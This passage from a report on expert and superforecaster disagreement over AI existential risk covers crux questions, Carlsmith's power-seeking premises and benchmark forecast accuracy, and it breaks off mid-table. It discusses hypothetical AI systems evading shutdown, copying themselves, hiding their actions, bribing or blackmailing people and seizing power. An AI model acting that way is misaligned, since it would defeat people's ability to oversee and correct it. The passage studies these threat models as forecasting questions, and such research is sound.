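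Another reason for caution is that answers differed between the quick and careful versions of the same question. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if two escalating AI disasters occurred, but after an hour's thought the figure was 17%. The median skeptic gave a 15% chance that the US would adopt at least four of Muehlhauser's policies and about a 50% chance that it would adopt at least five, even though adopting five can't be more likely than adopting four. The deadlines may have differed by up to a year, and the news was changing quickly in those weeks, but many of the quick answers don't seem to have been very stable.

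### The strongest shared crux

The question that did most to narrow the groups' disagreement was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by 31 December 2030 that the most advanced AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, which was called ARC Evals at the time, tests whether advanced AI models could cause catastrophes.

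The Institute found this using value of discrimination (VOD), which measures how much an answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people. It first measures their disagreement, D, by asking how much each would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. If their estimates are a and b:

D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

VOD is today's disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect after the answer:

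VOD = D now − [w × D if yes + (1 − w) × D if no]

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a yes. To find it, the Institute converts both probabilities into odds, multiplies them, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability. A positive VOD means the two people should end up closer together, and a negative one further apart.

The METR question, in its quick or careful version, was the best question for narrowing the gap in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The next best question, whether an AI would write and release better AI-writing software without being asked, came first in only seven pairs.

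Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group, were the median pair by the share of their disagreement that the careful version would remove.

| | Chance of yes | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap (percentage points) | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake's odds of a yes are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. With this weight, the VOD formula shows the pair's disagreement shrinking by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into a gap that falls from 22.7 points to 21.48. (Averaging the two gaps in percentage points with the same weight gives 21.7 instead, so the narrowing is about one point either way.)

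Yael and Blake would disagree more if the answer is yes, because Yael would become much more worried while Blake would hardly change. They would disagree less only if the answer is no, and only because Yael would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues stress that resolving the crux doesn't make the two sides move toward each other.

The expected narrowing also depends on whose probability one uses. If Yael is right that a yes has a 31.5% chance, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. If Blake's 15% is right, it falls to about 20.9. Each person's possible future estimates average back to their current one, so if two people agreed on the chance of a yes, the expected gap between them would equal today's gap, provided the same person stayed more worried. A question can therefore be expected to bring two people closer only if they disagree about how likely a yes is. The METR question meets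 this condition because the concerned group gives a yes a much higher chance than the skeptics do, although neither group thinks a yes is likely.

The same arithmetic explains why the question about five alignment researchers increased expected disagreement the most. The middle pair for that question was Riley, from the concerned group, who put the risk at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic, who put it at one in a billion. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't, while Claire's wouldn't move. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would become less worried and Claire thought there was a 1% chance, so the compromise probability is about 5%. The outcome that raises Riley's estimate therefore gets about 95% of the weight, and the expected gap grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

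The METR question was the best shared test the project found. The median skeptic gave a yes only a 1% chance but said it would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant gave a yes a 25% chance and would put the risk at 25% after it. A yes would therefore cut the ratio between the groups' estimates from 250 to 25, but the gap in percentage points would hardly change. A no would lower the concerned group's median only to 22.8%, so most of the disagreement would remain either way.

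Several cruxes together could probably change minds more than one could, but one can't simply add up the percentages. If AI systems are caught copying themselves, they are probably also better at writing AI software, so learning the second fact would add less new information. The Institute didn't ask how people would react to combinations of events.

### When the same answer is good news and bad news

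Nearly all the skeptics would be more worried if evaluators found the three abilities. The exception, called James, said that the abilities might exist only in a weak form, that evaluators could find them without any AI system being loose in the world, and that the finding would probably lead people to improve their safeguards.

The concerned group was more divided. One member, Xander, would add ten percentage points to the risk, because such a finding would mean that powerful AI was coming sooner. Zoe and Wesley would be less worried, because evaluators would have caught the danger in time to act. Riley thought both effects were real and didn't know how they would balance out, and Yael was "really confused".

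Participants also split over very fast economic growth. If world output jumped by 15% in a year before 2070, ten of the 22 would be more worried, eight would be less worried and four wouldn't change their view. Such growth could show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, but it could also show that people controlled AI well enough to get rich from it.

One of two reasons for these split reactions is that the Institute's question was ambiguous. It could mean "how much would this event itself change the risk?" or "what would you think if you woke up in 2030 and learned that it had happened?" A strict AI law might reduce the risk, but news that a government had passed one might mean that something frightening had happened first. Rosenberg and colleagues judged from the written explanations that most participants were answering the second question. So someone who gave a higher estimate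 after a new law didn't necessarily think the law was harmful.

The other reason is that people imagine different events that would make the answer to the same question yes. If the question is whether an AI will resist being switched off, a worried person may picture it holding out against a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture a laboratory demonstration that only technically counts. They might react the same way to either event, but their forecasts would make them appear to disagree about what the evidence means.

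Three members of the concerned group lowered their estimates during the project because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously, yet questions about specific policies did poorly as cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues say these results seem inconsistent. Perhaps the general change in attitude mattered more to these three than whether any particular list of policies became law. The concerned group also gave at least four of Muehlhauser's policies a 65% chance of becoming law, so their estimates may have already largely reflected this expected progress.

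### What would count as a yes

The METR question requires an evaluator to conclude that the most advanced models have all three abilities, and to have seen them in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it. If several evaluators disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe. An incident in which an AI system copied itself or broke out of a test would be relevant evidence but wouldn't settle the question on its own.

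"Avoid being shut down" is the vaguest part. It could mean that an AI system rents computers from several companies, so that a new copy starts whenever someone deletes an old one. It could also mean that the system breaks into secure data centres and hides there, which is much harder, especially for models that need specialised hardware. Someone who had the first meaning in mind would conclude that this had happened much sooner than someone who had the second, and would have less reason to be frightened by it.

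### Looking for better questions

Rosenberg and colleagues admitted that they might have missed the best cruxes, and invited readers to find better ones. The Institute was already running another project that searched for them more systematically. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Many of the experts had experience in AI safety or governance, and 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%.

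Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked the person to estimate the probability of extinction, then to name an event that would raise that estimate substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The person then imagined that this event had happened and named a later one that would raise the estimate further, usually working through three dates before 2100. The result is a "conditional tree", a diagram of events in which each event changes the probability of what comes next. The Institute promised interviewees $1,000 if one of the most valuable questions came from their interview.

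Staff turned the answers into 75 questions about future events, each with precise rules. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters and one with a comparable record, estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the extinction risk. The Institute then compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting websites.

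Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions with 2030 deadlines, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. If the two sets were equally informative, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. The later questions, with deadlines between 2050 and 2070, were 11 times as informative in the sample, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

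The most informative question was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. On average, it was 6.34% as informative as a crystal ball. The most informative question with a 2030 deadline scored 3.55%. It was whether AI systems would take away large numbers of people's basic freedoms or access to their property, for example by freezing assets belonging to at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The top question from the forecasting websites, on whether OpenAI would solve the problem of aligning superintelligent AI, scored only 0.28%.

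The ninefold advantage was over a weak set of comparison questions. People on forecasting websites choose questions they find interesting or important, and nobody had picked the popular ones for what they would reveal about extinction in 2100. The panel had only eight people, all relatively skeptical about AI risk, and some of the study's forecasts took a minute or less. So the study is some evidence that careful interviews produce better questions for people like the panelists, but weaker evidence about which questions would be informative for AI experts, let alone which would bring the two groups closer to agreement.

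The interviews did support one pattern from the 2023 collaboration: superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. The experts also valued those questions, but they were more interested than the superforecasters in whether AI was aligned and how capable it had become. McCaslin and colleagues had too few participants to be confident about the difference, but two studies using different methods found that superforecasters mostly want to see AI do something terrible before they worry much more, while many of the experts would react to earlier signs.

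## Which steps of the argument the two sides dispute

Two people can agree with most of an argument for AI catastrophe and still give very different probabilities, because doubting one step is enough to make the conclusion unlikely. Between September 2022 and May 2023, Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's forecasting team, asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of each step of one such argument. They accepted the early steps more readily than its author did, but doubted the steps about what would happen once AI systems were in use and seeking power.

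### One argument in six premises

The argument comes from a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy. He argued that companies may build AI systems that make plans and seek power in ways nobody intended, until people permanently lose control. He broke this into six premises about the world by 2070, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about a 5% chance that all six are true.

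The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project with Good Judgment. When FTX collapsed, Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, took over. It lists the contract at $231,000. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom counted as AI experts, first reviewed the report alone. They then questioned one another on a shared platform, where more superforecasters joined them. Everyone had a last chance to revise in May 2023.

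In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith compared the superforecasters' final medians with his own probabilities. The last two columns below show the product of each side's probabilities up to and including that row.

| Premise (by 2070, if those above it are true) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith so far | Superforecasters so far |
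|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can affordably build AI systems that plan and understand how to gain power | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 20.8% | 41.8% |
| High-impact failures: some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
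| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.52% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.21% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that dangerous AI systems would be feasible, that people would want them, and that safe ones would be much harder to build. Their combined probability for these three premises was twice his. They gave the other three premises a much lower combined probability than he did, so their final risk estimate was about a twenty-fifth of his.

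The disempowerment step matters most, because giving it Carlsmith's 40% and changing nothing else would raise the superforecasters' product from 0.21% to 1.7%. Using his number only for high-impact failures would raise it to 0.54%, and using it only for catastrophe, to 0.50%. So the typical superforecaster in this project could imagine AI systems doing a trillion dollars of damage, but thought people would almost certainly stop them before losing control for good.

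The catastrophe premise depends on whether a world run by machines could still be a good one. Carlsmith regarded this as largely a matter of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters. Without that premise, the two chains of probabilities multiply to 5.4% and 0.52%, so a tenfold difference remains on questions of fact.

The table also uses Carlsmith's original numbers. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a later summary of his report, a year after writing the report he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. By the time the superforecasters finished, the disagreement was probably larger than the table shows.

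### The trouble with multiplying

Multiplying a long list of probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. Six premises at 90% each give a combined probability of 53%, and six at 80% give 26%. Critics of arguments like Carlsmith's call this the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is that when estimating each premise, people forget to assume the earlier ones are true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, then safety training and the first attempts at control have failed, and the chance of things getting worse should be higher than it looks from today. People may also be reluctant to give any single premise 98% or 99%, even when they are that confident.

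Carlsmith took the worry seriously when a reader raised it about his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. But he replied that not breaking an argument into steps can hide how many assumptions it depends on, and he added an appendix that restated his argument with fewer premises. Good Judgment's survey also asked the superforecasters whether the probability they got by multiplying differed from the one they would have given directly.

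In the first round, most of the 21 people gave an overall estimate close to the product of the probabilities they gave the six premises. Two of the AI experts gave much higher overall estimates. One put the overall risk at 5%, though their premises multiply to 0.007%, and the other put it at 15%, though theirs multiply to 0.4%. Either they had set some of the probabilities too low or they were counting dangers the six premises leave out.

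The group's medians fit together less well. Between the first and final rounds, the product of the premise medians fell from about 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%. The premise medians don't have to multiply to the overall median, and new people had joined, but the mismatch is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures. For instance, the eightfold difference on disempowerment was only threefold in the first round, when the superforecasters' median was 13.5%, though it was still the largest difference on any premise.

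Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response to the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust their numbers about such distant questions, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He still thought he had to lower it somewhat, because high numbers from them would have made him more worried. He also suspected that good forecasters do better because of how much weight they give each consideration, which may not show in what they write. If so, unpersuasive reviews are a weak reason to discount their numbers.

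He took this project and the 2022 tournament together as a sign that superforecasters give lower estimates than he does even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. A tournament participant objected in the comments that people in their part of the tournament had hardly argued at all. This objection applies less to the Good Judgment project, because its participants reviewed one specific report.

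The superforecasters also answered some questions outside the six premises. They gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that losing control of it would lead to existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their 1% estimate for 2070, even though it excludes any danger from AGI that arrives after 2070. They saw more danger over the longer period, and participants in the 2023 collaboration differed greatly over how long the danger would take to arrive.

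### Powerful AI by 2100, and then a long wait

In that collaboration, the skeptic group's final median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. But both groups thought powerful AI would probably exist by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined it as AI that outperforms people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of the areas that matter to the economy. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

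They then disagreed by four centuries about what would follow. The Institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". (Some participants added that being displaced needn't be bad.)

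It may seem odd to expect machines that outthink people at nearly everything by 2100 and then to wait another 350 years for them to take charge. The Institute called three of the skeptics to ask about this and went through the others' written reasons. They had several explanations:

- The last few percent of tasks could be the important ones. Self-driving cars handled most driving long before they could do without people.
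- Machines often find physical skills harder than intellectual ones, and power over the physical world may require both.
- AI might run out of useful text to learn from. Two skeptics said they would change their views if it could learn from sight and touch the way people do.
- People might build powerful AI and decide not to use it widely, because of its cost or its dangers. The median skeptic gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

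In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggested that the two groups might also have pictured different AI systems when they read the definition, since a system that barely passes the 95% mark is much less impressive than one that passes it easily.

The concerned group thought the wait would be short because AI would do the remaining work itself. Once a system could do AI research as well as a person, people could run many copies cheaply, and those copies could improve the next system. The group also didn't think AI would need robots. One of them, Quentin, pointed out that it could act through computers, or bribe and blackmail people into acting for it.

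The skeptics' forecasts give their argument about robots only limited support. Flint, a skeptic who thought AI would first need a major physical presence in people's lives, gave a 75% chance that by 2030 a robot could assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. Flint's estimate of the risk would stay at 1.1% whether or not this happened. Assembling a model car is much easier than doing the work of a robot workforce, but the unchanged estimate suggests that Flint's estimate was low for reasons other than robotics.

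### Why would it want to?

The collaboration also asked separately about three ways AI could cause human extinction by 2100. These are the medians:

| Cause of extinction | Skeptic | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone intentionally | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
| AI kills everyone unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| People use AI to kill everyone | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |

The two groups disagreed much less about the risk of people using AI to cause extinction than about the risk of an AI doing so on its own. If the skeptics doubted only that anyone could kill eight billion people, the disagreement should have been nearly as large in both cases. Part of the difference could arise because the concerned group thinks an independent AI would be more capable than a terrorist with an AI assistant. But the difference also fits what Rosenberg and colleagues found in the written debate,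 where whether AI would acquire dangerous goals was one of the main points of dispute.

Skeptics thought an advanced AI could have a huge range of goals, only a few of which require getting rid of people. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and believed several other skeptics would find that high. Blake made an analogy to cockroaches, saying that people kill the ones in their kitchens but nobody goes into the forest to hunt down the rest.

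The concerned group replied that an AI could cause human extinction without hating anyone. People have driven species to extinction by turning their habitat into farms and cities, and an AI pursuing an unrelated goal might use up the land, energy and materials humans depend on. It might also see humans as a threat, since people who had built one powerful AI could build a rival.

Blake found this picture of a superintelligence rather stupid. Blake argued that an entity that understood the universe better than we do would surely have something better to do than maraud around it like a "digital T-Rex". A moderator pointed out that the nobler pursuits Blake had suggested, such as exploring the universe's mysteries or creating beauty, would also take energy and resources. An AI with admirable interests could therefore still compete with us for what it needs, but this doesn't show that it would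 take everything or that it couldn't get enough by trading.

Some skeptics expected AI to pick up human values from the human writing it learns from. Stella, in the concerned group, thought it might learn only to imitate those values. A person can predict an animal's behavior well without thinking like the animal. Similarly, an AI that predicts people well might work quite differently from a human mind and behave unexpectedly in situations unlike its training. Stella also thought that somebody would eventually build an AI with an unlimited goal, however careful everyone else was. AI systems kept safe by strict limits on what they could do might then be unable to stop it.

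### Survivors and safeguards

Some skeptics argued that killing everyone would still be hard. Gus thought an all-out nuclear war would very likely kill 60% of humanity but was unlikely to kill 99.99%. Claire brought up Iqaluit in the Canadian Arctic, which has nearly 10,000 people and no road to anywhere else. Ike noted that about three quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live off the land in rural areas, and that if only they survived, more than seven million people would be left.

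Iqaluit is a weaker example than it seems because the collaboration also counted a lasting fall below one million people as an existential catastrophe. To avoid one, the town's residents would have to repopulate the world, or at least much of Canada. Seven million survivors in Papua New Guinea would be enough on their own, provided their numbers and the economy held up.

The concerned group thought that people who gave these examples underestimated what a superintelligent AI could do. Pascal imagined it spending years winning public support for changes that left few people in remote places, and keeping good records of where those people lived. Ume argued that our failure to think of a workable plan should not reassure us much, since the AI would be better at planning. Gus answered that thinking of a plan is different from carrying it out, and that most plans might fail at the second step.

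In the Good Judgment project, the superforecasters gave only 5% to Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, which doesn't require anybody to die, so the difficulty of killing people can't explain the project's results. Their low number makes more sense if they expected people to respond effectively once AI had done serious damage. Whether people would do so was another of the main disputes in the collaboration.

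James, a skeptic, compared society to an immune system. If an AI did something bad by 2030, he would be less worried than one might expect, because people would react to it. He also described a "warning paradox," in which his forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high. Their fear made it more likely that someone would fix the problem. Other skeptics expected governments and companies to test anything important thoroughly before relying on it.

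Riley, from the concerned group, thought the historical record was much worse than that. The world came close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, nuclear weapons spread despite efforts to stop them, and governments have responded poorly to climate change although many people think it could end civilisation. Riley also said that regulation tends to arrive years after the first problems, and that companies have strong reasons to take risks when they would keep the profits but everyone would suffer the disaster.

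Both sides can cite nuclear weapons as evidence. People have avoided nuclear war since 1945, which fits James's argument that society responds to danger like an immune system. But they had decades to learn, and nuclear weapons can't work around precautions by themselves. James's argument is strong if AI improves slowly and early failures are visible and survivable. However, if the first serious failure involves a system that can hide what it is doing, people may have nothing to react to until it is too late.

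### A thousand years of risk

At a participant's suggestion, the Institute also asked about the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes by 3023. These included human extinction caused by AI, a fall in population of at least half because of AI misuse or misaligned AI, and a collapse in well-being so severe that people on average rated their lives below 4 out of 10. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that at least one of these would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

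| When the bad outcome happens | Skeptic | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(The skeptics' medians add up to almost 110%, because the Institute took each median separately. Adding up the three periods instead would put both groups' total risk at about 39%.)

Some of the disagreement about this century is therefore about when things will go wrong. Suppose a 30% risk is spread evenly over the thousand years after 2023, with the same chance of disaster every year. The chance of getting through all thousand years is 0.7, so the chance of getting through the 77 years to 2100 is:

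0.7^(77/1000) = 0.973

That leaves a risk of only 2.7% before 2100. Even the concerned group's 40% would fall to 3.9% if they spread it out this way. A person can think AI will probably do something terrible one day and still think it is unlikely to happen before 2100.

The skeptics' 7.6% before 2100 is almost three times what an even spread of their risk over time would give, and they saw the greatest danger per year in the 22nd century. The concerned group put nearly all its risk before 2100. They seem to have thought that humanity would either suffer a disaster from advanced AI soon or be permanently safe from it, whereas the skeptics expected the danger to last.

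Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, took the result to mean that even the skeptics weren't confident that things would go well, and just thought they would take longer to go badly. If she is right, both groups should want many of the same precautions. Karger agreed that both were concerned about AI and strongly disagreed about timing.

The two sides disagree mainly about timing for the wider set of outcomes, but not for extinction. The concerned group's estimate for the wider set before 2100 was 35%, 4.6 times the skeptics' 7.6%. Its estimate for existential catastrophe by then was 20%, about 167 times the skeptics'. Timing can account for at most the factor of 4.6. The remaining factor of 36 comes from how likely each group thought it was that a disaster this century would be an existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe made up 57% of the concerned group's estimate for the wider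 set, but under 2% of the skeptics'. This split is only approximate because the figures are medians of different questions, but no reasonable adjustment would make timing the larger part.

The skeptics were more worried than the concerned group about one of the milder outcomes. They gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI so badly by 2100 that average life ratings fell below 4 out of 10, while the concerned group gave 2%. Two people could also both see a 35% chance of disaster over a thousand years but have different disasters in mind, such as extinction or centuries of misery under a well-equipped dictator.

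### Which claim is the extraordinary one?

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that many arguments about AI turned into arguments about how the world works in general. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would be gone within 77 years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on surviving alongside something much smarter than they are.

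The skeptics expected change to be slow, because new technology takes decades to spread and people resist it. The concerned group pointed to the many large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. They said that our long survival proves little, since for most of that time we had no smarter rival. Blake answered that people are deciding how to build and regulate AI, and that looking only at what the technology can do ignores those decisions. Mammoths had no such influence over humans, but this difference weakens the comparison only to the extent that people can control AI. The disagreement therefore depends partly on the dispute about safeguards.

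The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Blake thought that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory rests on something like mathematics, and cited the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000 as an example of clever people worrying one another. Gus had been suspicious of thought experiments since college. The concerned group distrusted base rates, at least for something this new. Wesley pointed out that different comparisons suggest very different starting estimates, which should make people less confident in an extremely low one.

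Both groups knew their own method had limits. The concerned participants knew that many technologies predicted to bring huge changes had turned out not to matter much, and the skeptics knew that no past event is a perfect comparison and that some big changes are fast. They still found each other's reasoning frustrating. A concerned reader who wants to know which step of the argument is wrong may hear skeptics repeat that the future is hard to predict, while a skeptical reader who asks exactly how an AI would kill everyone may get more theory.

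On a video call, Wesley tried to understand why Blake was so unworried. Blake agreed that current safeguards didn't look sufficient and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time, but still put the risk at a fraction of a percent. Wesley couldn't see how those views fitted together. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for countless possibilities nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why humans should turn out fine in 99% of those, arguing that if you rearranged all the atoms in the universe at random, the result would hardly ever include people.

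Wesley's question is good, because uncertainty about the future isn't in itself a reason to expect survival. His example is weaker, because nobody is rearranging the atoms at random, and the future starts from a world with eight billion people who want to stay alive. Blake needed a reason to think this advantage would last against a smarter opponent, and Wesley needed a reason to think it wouldn't, but neither had offered one by the end of the call.

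### Many failures or many successes

Teshi, a member of the concerned group, thought the two sides were multiplying the probabilities of different events. Skeptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that had to go wrong for humanity to die out and got a low chance of extinction, while the concerned group multiplied the probabilities of the things that had to go right for humanity to survive and got a low chance of survival. Teshi called the skeptics' approach "default-success" and the concerned group's approach "default-failure".

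The skeptics and the concerned group disagree about whether one working safeguard is enough to prevent a disaster, so they could agree on how reliable each safeguard is and still reach very different estimates of the risk. Suppose there are three safeguards, each with a 50% chance of working, independently of the others. If any one of them is enough, a disaster requires all three to fail, and the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If humanity needs all three, the chance of disaster is 87.5%.

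Both calculations are also wrong if the safeguards tend to fail together. An AI clever enough to fool its testers might fool regulators too. If all three safeguards always worked or failed together, the chance of disaster would be 50% with either list. The critics of Carlsmith's method worried that ignoring such links makes the risk look too small, but doing so can make it look too large when someone multiplies the conditions for survival.

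Neither list settles the matter. The skeptics still need to explain why a single successful defence would be enough against many AI systems built by many companies over many years, and the concerned group needs to explain why one failure would be fatal when people have recovered from most of their mistakes with other technologies.

### Friends, temperament and motives

If two people understand each other's arguments and still disagree, the cause may lie partly outside the arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues suggested that social incentives, professional training and personality may shape the estimates, and cited psychological research on how people reason towards conclusions they already favor. Blake thought the concerned group spent too much time in "silos" with people who shared its views. But most of the skeptics also belonged to a close community, the superforecasters.

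The Institute's staff noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and wrote more emails, which suggested that they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody gave either group a personality test. The Institute had also picked the skeptics partly for their good work in the tournament, which probably favored conscientious people. The concerned group wasn't selected this way, so the difference may be weak evidence of how conscientiousness affects views of AI.

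The Good Judgment project offers a slightly better comparison, because it included superforecasters with and without expertise in AI. In the first round, the median overall estimate was about 0.15% among the ten AI experts and about 0.35% among the eight others who gave a single number. Both are far below Carlsmith's 5%. The typical superforecaster with AI expertise was no more worried than the typical one without it. This could mean that superforecasters absorb their community's low estimates, or equally that people with good forecasting habits reach low estimates however much they know about AI. The groups were small and their members disagreed widely, with the AI experts' estimates ranging from zero to 15%, so the similarity between the groups might be due to chance.

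Rosenberg and colleagues suggested studying other debates to see whether the same people still trust or distrust long theoretical arguments, and whether that trust is associated with forecasting accuracy. If the skeptics were equally doubtful about long arguments in economics or medicine, their low estimates of extinction risk would have less to do with anything particular about AI. Researchers would still need a record of correct and incorrect forecasts to tell whether those doubts were justified.

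## How the short-term AI forecasts turned out

Since 2021, forecasters have predicted what AI systems would be able to do by dates that have now passed. Most of their biggest errors came from underestimating AI. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters underestimated AI more than the experts did, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects.

### The first benchmark contests

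Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started one of the earliest of these contests in August 2021. His group paid forecasters on Hypermind, a prediction platform, to forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems. They gave forecasts for 30 June in each of the next four years. In the first year they did as follows:

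| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions, without multiple choice | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Classifying images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

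The scores on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the range that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. Progress on altered images was slower than they expected, which worried Steinhardt because it suggested that AI's capabilities were improving faster than its reliability.

When the contest began, the best AI score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 52% by 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that their forecast was so high. AI nearly reached 52% three years early, and in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) told a workshop that progress had been much faster than predicted.

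The first year's miss was so large partly because Google published the 50.3% result, from its language model Minerva, on the day of the deadline. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. But the forecasters would still have been far too low the following year. They had expected 21% by June 2023, and the best score by then was 69.6%.

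The Hypermind forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prize money was about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's website also limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, the group of forecasters with strong records, about $2,500 for a forecast without those limits. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the best score on MATH would be above 50.3% even by 2026. Samotsvety's members also gave a 25% chance to an AI takeover by 2100, so forecasters could be worried about AI without expecting it to improve quickly.

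### Whether AI experts did better

Based on informal conversations, Steinhardt at first suspected that AI researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. At least one person had told his group that the MATH benchmark was pointless because AI was so far from solving it. He changed his mind after comparing written forecasts. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself roughly equal first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and then Hypermind.

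Steinhardt based his own ranking on just two forecasts, for MATH and MMLU in June 2023. Both results fell well within the ranges he had published a year earlier. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH that year but missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing AI models would already give 74.2%.

The tournament's participants were harder to rank because they had predicted AI's scores for 2024 and 2030, not 2023. Steinhardt used Metaculus forecasts from August 2023 as a stand-in for the 2024 results. He looked at each group's 95th percentile, the score it thought AI had a 5% chance of beating. According to Metaculus, AI had a 25% chance of beating the superforecasters' 95th percentile on MATH and a 50% chance on MMLU. For the AI experts, the figures were 15% and 30%. Both groups seemed too sure that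 progress would be slow, especially the superforecasters.

In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, although Minerva had reached 50% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt attributed the low forecast to their failure to predict Minerva, which he took as a sign of poor intuitions about AI progress, though he allowed that they might have run out of time. The experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time, which is an advantage of expertise but doesn't show better judgment about the future. The superforecasters raised their forecast later in the tournament. One participant cited the failure of the Hypermind forecasts as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

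Experts can also have private information. A participant in both the tournament and Steinhardt's contest commented that he skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. An expert who knew such a result and answered anyway would have looked like an excellent forecaster.

These contests covered only a few benchmarks, and forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Open Philanthropy checked forecasts from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found no evidence that they were too high or too low overall. A commenter on *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* cited another analysis, which found weak evidence that Metaculus users expected more progress than occurred. The commenter thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh the other results.

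### What the tournament's participants expected from AI

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported the first results for the tournament, covering the 38 questions that had answers by then. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to four AI outcomes.

| Result | What it tests | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
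|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | Competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
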